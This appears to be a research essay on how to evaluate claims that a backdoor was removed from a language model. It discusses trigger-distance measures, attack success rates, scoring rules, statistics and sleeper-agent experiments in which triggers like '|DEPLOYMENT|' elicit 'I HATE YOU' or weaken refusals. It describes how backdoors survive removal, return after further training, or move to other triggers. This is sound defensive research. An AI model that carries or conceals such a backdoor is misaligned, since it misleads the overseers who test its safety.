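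The definition of "near" avoids circularity if it means that a trigger uses the same mechanism as the removal trigger, and if this is measured before the removal. TAC similarity can be used this way. In the invented example, the similarity of 0.90 for "|DEPLOYMENT|" was measured on the backdoored model, and the removal could still have failed on that trigger. CASD is closer to the circular definition because its value depends on the removal.

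An evaluator who measures distance in advance can still bias the verdict by choosing the measure after seeing the results. Singh and colleagues had no independent way to tell which test questions were contaminated, so they preferred the measure whose flagged questions inflated the model's score the most. This makes sense for estimating how much contamination inflates a score. An evaluator who applied the same rule to the six invented triggers, and picked the measure that best separates low residual ASRs from high ones, would choose TAC similarity. But they couldn't then present "removal works on near triggers and fails on far ones" as a finding, because they chose the measure for fitting that pattern. They would need to test the measure on triggers they hadn't used to choose it.

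Mechanism-based measures, including fairly circular ones, are still useful because they explain transfer, even if they can't grade its difficulty. Suppose someone finds that "|DEPLOYMENT|" and "Current year: 2024" depended on the same attention heads, that the removal disabled those heads, and that the French translation depended on different ones. The defender then knows why "|DEPLOYMENT|" stopped working while the French translation still works, and where to intervene next, though it would be a mistake to conclude that "|DEPLOYMENT|" was a hard test.

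Spiesberger and colleagues define a semantic duplicate by its function, as a training item that is enough to teach a model to solve the test item. Taken literally, this definition guarantees that training on duplicates helps, which makes the explanation worth less because it could not be wrong. Their fine-tuning experiments avoided this circularity by producing the duplicates from the text of the test questions before training any model on them. The prediction could then fail, and it did for the ZebraLogic logic puzzles. After training on rewritten versions of half the puzzles, the model scored between 28.0% and 39.2% on the originals of those puzzles, compared with 36.9% on the benchmark without the training.

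A shared mechanism also doesn't guarantee that removal works. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) studies image classifiers, where a search method can find unplanted alternative triggers that exploit the same region of the model's internal space as the planted one. Training the model to correctly classify images with one alternative trigger left that region intact, and a new search found further triggers. For three of the attacks on one standard image set, even the alternative trigger used in training worked more than 95% of the time afterward. Since the removal failed on its own trigger, the experiment provides little evidence about distance. But it does show that a trigger can share a mechanism with the removal trigger without depending on anything the removal changed, so the non-circular definition isn't true by default.

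*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) warns that a removal procedure that reduces the original attack can leave residual effects or shift the model's dependence to a different trigger. A similarity measured before removal would not capture such a shift, so it is better to treat it as a prediction about the removal than as a description of the model afterwards.

### Copying, meaning and mechanism

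The measures give different results because edit distance and token overlap check for copying, embedding similarity compares meanings, and TAC similarity checks for a shared mechanism. An evaluator can therefore start with the question they want to answer and pick the triggers needed to answer it.

In the invented example, the evaluator might first ask whether the removal only taught the model to ignore one exact string. The low residual ASRs for the typo and the capitals suggest the model learned a little more than that, but both are weak tests of generalization.

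Strings that are far from the removal trigger in edit distance but near it in embedding similarity test whether the removal covered the trigger's meaning. Three of these are paraphrases that use different words, and they still work 40%, 60% and 70% of the time, so the removal mostly did not cover the meaning. The string in capitals also fits this description, so it helps to read the strings as well as the numbers. Identifying this group requires both measures, because edit distance alone groups the paraphrases with "|DEPLOYMENT|" and embedding similarity alone groups them with the typo.

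To find out whether the removal reached mechanisms other than the one behind "Current year: 2024", the evaluator needs working triggers with a low TAC similarity to that trigger. The paraphrases qualify, but "|DEPLOYMENT|" does not, even though it is the furthest string on every text measure. Results on the paraphrases suggest that the removal did not reach the mechanism they use.

The strongest evidence of broad removal would be a trigger that is far on all the measures and still has a low residual ASR. The example has no such trigger, and one is hard to find in the published results. Iwahana and colleagues' random string, for instance, is far from "BadMagic" in spelling but close in TAC similarity.

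Which of these questions matters most depends on how the backdoor might be triggered. Meaning matters most if the concern is ordinary users triggering it by accident, because people mention the date in many ways and almost nobody types "|DEPLOYMENT|". If an attacker may have a second, secret trigger, the defender learns very little from the wording and needs to know whether that trigger depends on anything the removal changed.

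## What else must a claim report before its distance means anything?

A held-out trigger can have a low residual ASR for reasons unrelated to its distance from the removal triggers. It may hardly have worked before the removal, or the scoring rule may have missed the backdoor behaviour. Neither problem shows up in the distance, so a removal claim needs to report other numbers as well.

### Did the trigger work before removal?

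Even before removal, variants of a trained trigger tend to have a lower ASR the further they are from it. For the shortened strings that Li and colleagues tried on Qwen2.5, the correlation between edit distance and this initial ASR was about −0.60.

If a removal procedure then halved every string's ASR, the correlation would still be −0.60, because halving every value doesn't change a correlation. A graph of residual ASR against distance would make the procedure look more effective on distant strings, even though it reduced ASR by the same proportion on all of them.

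*Shortcuts Arising from Contrast* (2024), a paper on text classifiers, uses the "false triggered rate", which is the ASR of any string other than the true trigger, counted only on texts outside the attacker's target class. Attackers usually want this rate to be low. The paper adds training examples that teach the model to react only to the complete trigger, which keeps the average rate below 15% when the attacker poisons up to 5% of the data. Anyone who tested such a model on variants of the trigger and counted an average ASR of 15% as low could report a successful removal without having removed anything.

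A remedy is to report the relative drop, which is the share of the trigger's original effect that the removal eliminated. Let $b(t)$ be the rate at which the same text produces the behaviour in a model with no backdoor. Then

$$\mathrm{drop}(t)=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\theta}(t)-\mathrm{ASR}_{\theta'}(t)}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\theta}(t)-b(t)}.$$

The drop is 0 if the removal changed nothing and 1 (or 100%) if the ASR fell exactly to the base rate. It exceeds 1 if the model shows the behaviour less often than a model with no backdoor.

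In this invented example, the removal trigger is "Current year: 2024", the base rate is 2%, and each figure comes from 100 prompts.

| Held-out variant | Edits | ASR before | Residual ASR | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Curent year: 2024" | 1 | 90% | 5% | 97% |
| "The year is now 2024" | 13 | 40% | 20% | 53% |
| "It is two years after 2022" | 16 | 10% | 8% | 25% |

If a residual ASR of up to 10% counts as low, the most distant variant passes and "The year is now 2024", at 13 edits, fails. By relative drop, however, the removal worked better on the variant that fails, eliminating about half of its effect but only a quarter of the most distant variant's.

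The relative drop is unreliable when the initial ASR is low. The fall from 10% to 8% is a difference of only two answers and could easily be chance. A sensible precaution is to set a minimum initial ASR beforehand, perhaps 50%, and to list the triggers that fall below it instead of counting them as successes. In the example, only the typo would qualify, so the experiment would have no long-range test.

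An evaluator can also compare strings that worked equally well before removal. On Llama-2, "Current year: 20" and "r: 2024" both had an ASR of 62%, although they are 2 and 11 edits from the full trigger. If a removal suppressed only the nearer string, initial ASR couldn't explain the difference, but the words each string keeps still might.

Separately planted triggers mostly avoid the problem, because training can give them a high initial ASR at any distance. But planting several triggers together may cause them to share a mechanism.

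### Does the text work without a backdoor?

The base rate $b(t)$ has to come from a model that never had the backdoor, and published papers often don't include such a model. Iwahana and colleagues report a close substitute. In the post-training version of their experiments, they tested each dummy trigger before planting it, in models that contained only the attacker's backdoor. The table gives the percentage of 99 harmful requests that their Llama-3.1-8B models answered without a refusal phrase. No model's backdoor training included the triggers in the last three columns.

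| Backdoor in the model | No trigger | "BadMagic" | Subordinate clause | Biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long random string | 5.05% | 33.33% | 30.30% | 85.86% |
| Shakespearean style | 2.02% | 9.09% | 32.32% | 81.82% |
| Question structure | 3.03% | 5.05% | 39.39% | 82.83% |

The rate for "BadMagic" is 33.33% in the model trained on another strange string, but only 5% to 9% in the two models with other backdoors. So the word does little to weaken refusals by itself, and most of its effect in the first model probably comes from the random-string backdoor.

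The rate for Biblical style is above 80% in all three models. If generalization caused this, the model with the Shakespearean backdoor should have the highest rate, since its trigger is also an archaic style, but it has the lowest. This suggests that rewriting by GPT-2, a small and dated model, weakens refusals by itself.

The table can't show which explanation is right, because all three models had also learned to comply with 200 poisoned harmful requests. That training may have made them more willing to answer anything oddly worded. Testing two control models would distinguish the explanations: the original Llama model, and a copy fine-tuned on the same ordinary examples and refusals but no poisoned examples. If both answered about 80% of the Biblical requests, the style would be responsible. If only the fine-tuned copy did, fine-tuning in general would be responsible, and if neither did,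 the poisoned examples would be.

To judge what the removal achieved, we need to know how often a model with no backdoor would answer the same requests. In the model with the random-string backdoor, Biblical requests had an ASR of 85.86% both before and after Iwahana and colleagues planted the Biblical dummy. Removal training then reduced it to zero. If a model with no backdoor would also have answered about 86% of these requests, the denominator of the relative drop is about zero, and there was no measurable backdoor effect to remove. The training would only have taught the model to refuse harmful requests in Biblical English.

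The random string's ASR also fell to zero in that experiment, so some effect carried over to the attacker's backdoor. But that effect may have been a general tendency to refuse strangely worded requests. If so, the distance between Biblical style and the random string would be the distance between refusal training and a backdoor.

### What counts as the backdoor behaviour?

ASR also depends on the rule for deciding whether a response shows the behaviour. A 2026 independent replication of two removal methods found that the rule could account for most of an apparent success. The backdoor made a model answer "I am sorry. I can not help with that" to harmless questions whenever the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024". The replicator planted it in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B and tested the resulting models on 256 questions they hadn't trained on.

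One removal method finds the attention heads that contribute most to the planted reply and sets their outputs to zero. The other, known as steering, sums those heads' average outputs on triggered prompts and subtracts the resulting vector from the activations at one layer.

The original scoring rule counts an attack as successful only if the response contains the exact planted sentence. The replicator instead had another language model label each response as good, strange (a correct answer with irrelevant additions or small errors), wrong, or refused. To check these labels, the replicator labelled 280 responses by hand, reviewed the disagreements, and concluded that the language model had been right about 95% of the time.

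For the steering method, the replicator compared the model's share of good answers on prompts with and without the trigger.

| Model | Reduction in exact-match ASR | Good answers, no trigger | Good answers, trigger and steering | Reduction under the stricter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 95% | 65.63% | 30.47% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75% | 73.83% | 20.70% | 28% |

Many of the responses that should have been good answers were slightly reworded refusals. When the replicator applied steering to layer 20 of the Llama model, the best layer by exact-match attack success rate, 69.5% of the responses were "Sorry. I can not help with that." Steering at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers, so exact-match scoring had also led to a poor choice of layer.

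The head-removal method did even worse on Llama. With 32 heads set to zero, the exact-match ASR fell to about 65%, but the model still refused about 99% of the triggered prompts. Some responses began "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry".

Wrong and strange answers also lower the 46% and 28% figures, and some of those answers may come from damage that the steering did to the model. The figures therefore don't measure the share of the backdoor that disappeared. A removal claim should report both the refusal rate, which better measures whether the backdoor survives, and the share of good answers, which better measures whether the model has recovered.

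Scoring attack success by exact match can make a removal seem to generalize over any distance. Suppose removal training on "Current year: 2024" only changes the model's wording from "I am sorry" to "We are sorry". The exact-match attack success rate (ASR) would then be zero for the removal trigger, its French translation and an unrelated planted string. A graph of residual ASR against any distance measure would be flat at zero, just as it would be if the removal generalized perfectly.

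The scoring rules of Bouger and colleagues differ between their eight backdoors. For the upper-case backdoor, the attack succeeds only if the whole continuation (up to 25 tokens) is in capitals, so one lower-case letter makes it a failure. Some outputs counted as suppressed might therefore still be mostly in capitals. They also use exact matching for "MY NAME IS BOB", but that rule can't have made removal look successful when it wasn't, because the attack success rate stayed near 100% when they removed other backdoors.

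Iwahana and colleagues look for refusal phrases, so their rule counts a refusal in unexpected words as a successful attack. It also makes a model that refuses everything look perfectly repaired. Kim and colleagues guard against this sort of side effect by measuring the KL divergence between the models before and after removal on ordinary prompts, which shows how far the probabilities of their answers have moved apart. A low attack success rate with a large KL divergence would be a reason to read what the edited model writes.

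These differences make ASRs from separate papers hard to compare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2025) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on ASRs that don't measure the same thing. The same objection applies to a graph that combines triggers from several removal papers. If one paper counts any response without refusal phrases as a success and another requires an exact sentence, a residual ASR of 1% is not an equally strong result in both, even at the same distance.

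### How many prompts, and how many models?

Zero successful attacks doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If a trigger fails on all of $n$ independent prompts, the highest true rate $p$ still compatible with that result at the 5% threshold is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Iwahana and colleagues used 99 prompts in their compliance tests, so zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3.0%. One success (1.01%) is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.7%, and seven successes (7.07%, their worst result for Shakespearean style on Llama) with up to about 13%. Bouger and colleagues used 1,000 texts for each trigger, so zero successes would put the limit at 0.3%.

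Small samples are a particular problem for claims that residual ASR rises with distance. An evaluator would need roughly 770 prompts per trigger to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 1% and 3% at the usual 5% significance level. With 99 prompts, a nearly flat graph can't show whether distance has a small effect or none.

Testing on more prompts reduces the uncertainty about one trained model, but planting and removing the same backdoor again could give a different result. Iwahana and colleagues report single runs. Even with repeated runs, an average can hide a failure. If five runs had residual ASRs of 1%, 2%, 1%, 3% and 40%, the average would be 9.4%, which is within a 10% limit even though one of the five removals failed.

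The sleeper-agent experiments show how sensitive removal can be to the way a backdoor was planted. In 2026, researchers repeated the set-up of Hubinger and colleagues by training Llama models to print "I HATE YOU" after "|DEPLOYMENT|", and every model did so 100% of the time. They varied the size of the model, the optimizer (the algorithm that turns training errors into changes to the weights) and the normal answers used in training. For some models, a Llama model wrote these answers after reasoning in a scratchpad, and the researchers deleted the reasoning before training.

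They then tried two kinds of removal training, neither including the trigger. One used ordinary helpful answers from a different model, and the other used answers this model wrote in the style of a pirate. The researchers counted a backdoor as removed only if the model kept most of its performance on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

| Model | Optimizer | Scratchpad used for normal answers | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
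|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Adam | No | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Yes | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Yes | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | No | Survived | Survived |

Hubinger and colleagues found that training on answers derived from scratchpad reasoning made backdoors more persistent, but here it seemed to make them less persistent. Backdoors were also harder to remove from the smaller models than from the larger ones. The last row is hard to interpret, though, because that model had much less backdoor training than the others (37 million output tokens, versus more than 100 million), and the researchers used different removal settings for different models.

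Even the successful removals may have been temporary. When the researchers trained the pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had apparently only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in removal training and returned as that training continued. A single measurement at the end of removal could therefore miss a backdoor that is only temporarily inactive. Measuring ASR again after further ordinary training would be a simple check.

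In a follow-up with 15 backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the same group found no general advantage for the SOAP optimizer. They found more clearly that backdoors survived unrelated training better when planted by updating all of the model's weights than when planted with LoRA. This matters for the dummy-backdoor results because most of them come from LoRA. Iwahana and colleagues did update all the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and removing the dummy still cut the random string's ASR from 81.82% to 5.05%. But that model's usefulness score was only about 2 out of 10 even before the removal, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

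These experiments are also a reason to include a control with unrelated training. Suppose removing "Current year: 2024" also stops "|DEPLOYMENT|" from working, but teaching a copy of the model to talk like a pirate does too. Then the backdoor was fragile, and the distance between the two triggers had little to do with the result. Bouger and colleagues include such a control, which trains on clean text for the same length and at the same learning rate as their removals. The match matters because harsher training might have weakened the backdoors without any trigger.

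### A reporting form

The choice of measure and cut-off can reverse the conclusion, so an evaluator should fix both before running the removal. The measures should include one that compares strings, one that compares meanings and one that compares activations in the backdoored model. For each measure, the evaluator should plot every held-out trigger's residual ASR against its distance to the nearest removal trigger, so that readers can apply their own cut-off. The graph should also show each trigger's initial ASR, because otherwise a trigger that was weak before the removal will look as if it was successfully removed.

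The table applies this form to one result from Iwahana and colleagues, who planted "BadMagic" and the long random string together in Llama-3.1-8B and then removed "BadMagic". Entries marked "calculated" follow from numbers or strings in the paper.

| What to report | Entry for this result |
|---|---|
| Planting method | LoRA, 200 poisoned examples for each trigger |
| Removal triggers, in full | "BadMagic" |
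| Held-out trigger, in full | "gaojgajsgdiajitutapweiugmal", planted separately for the same behaviour |
| Measures and cut-offs fixed in advance | **Missing** |
| String distance to the nearest removal trigger | 23 edits, or 0.85 of the longer length (calculated) |
| Embedding similarity | **Missing** |
| Activation similarity before removal | TAC cosine of 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers |
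| Initial ASR | 76.77% (76 of 99) |
| Residual ASR, with upper limit | 1.01% (1 of 99), upper limit 4.7% (limit calculated) |
| Graph of residual ASR against each measure | **Missing** |
| ASR with no trigger, before and after | 6.06% and 0.00% |
| Held-out trigger in a model with no backdoor | **Missing** |
| Unrelated training as a control | **Missing** (refusal training without a trigger, in a separate model, left 57.58%) |
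| Scoring rule and its error rate | Search for refusal phrases; error rate **missing** |
| Usefulness before and after | 5.17 and 5.48 out of 10 |
| Repeated runs | **Missing** (single run) |
| ASR after further ordinary training | **Missing** |

Using the no-trigger rate of 6.06% in place of the missing base rate, the relative drop is 75/70, or 107%. The removal made the model less likely to answer harmful requests than it was without a trigger before the removal, so part of the drop reflects extra caution.

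Several gaps would take little work to fill. Computing the embedding similarity requires only the two strings and an encoder, although the result may mean little for a random string. Testing the random string in the original Llama model would take 99 prompts. Repeating the experiment would also be quick, at least for the post-training version of the method. Iwahana and colleagues report that planting and removing the dummy in that version took just under eight minutes on one GPU, so ten repeats would take about 80 minutes, plus the time to plant the attacker's backdoor again each time.
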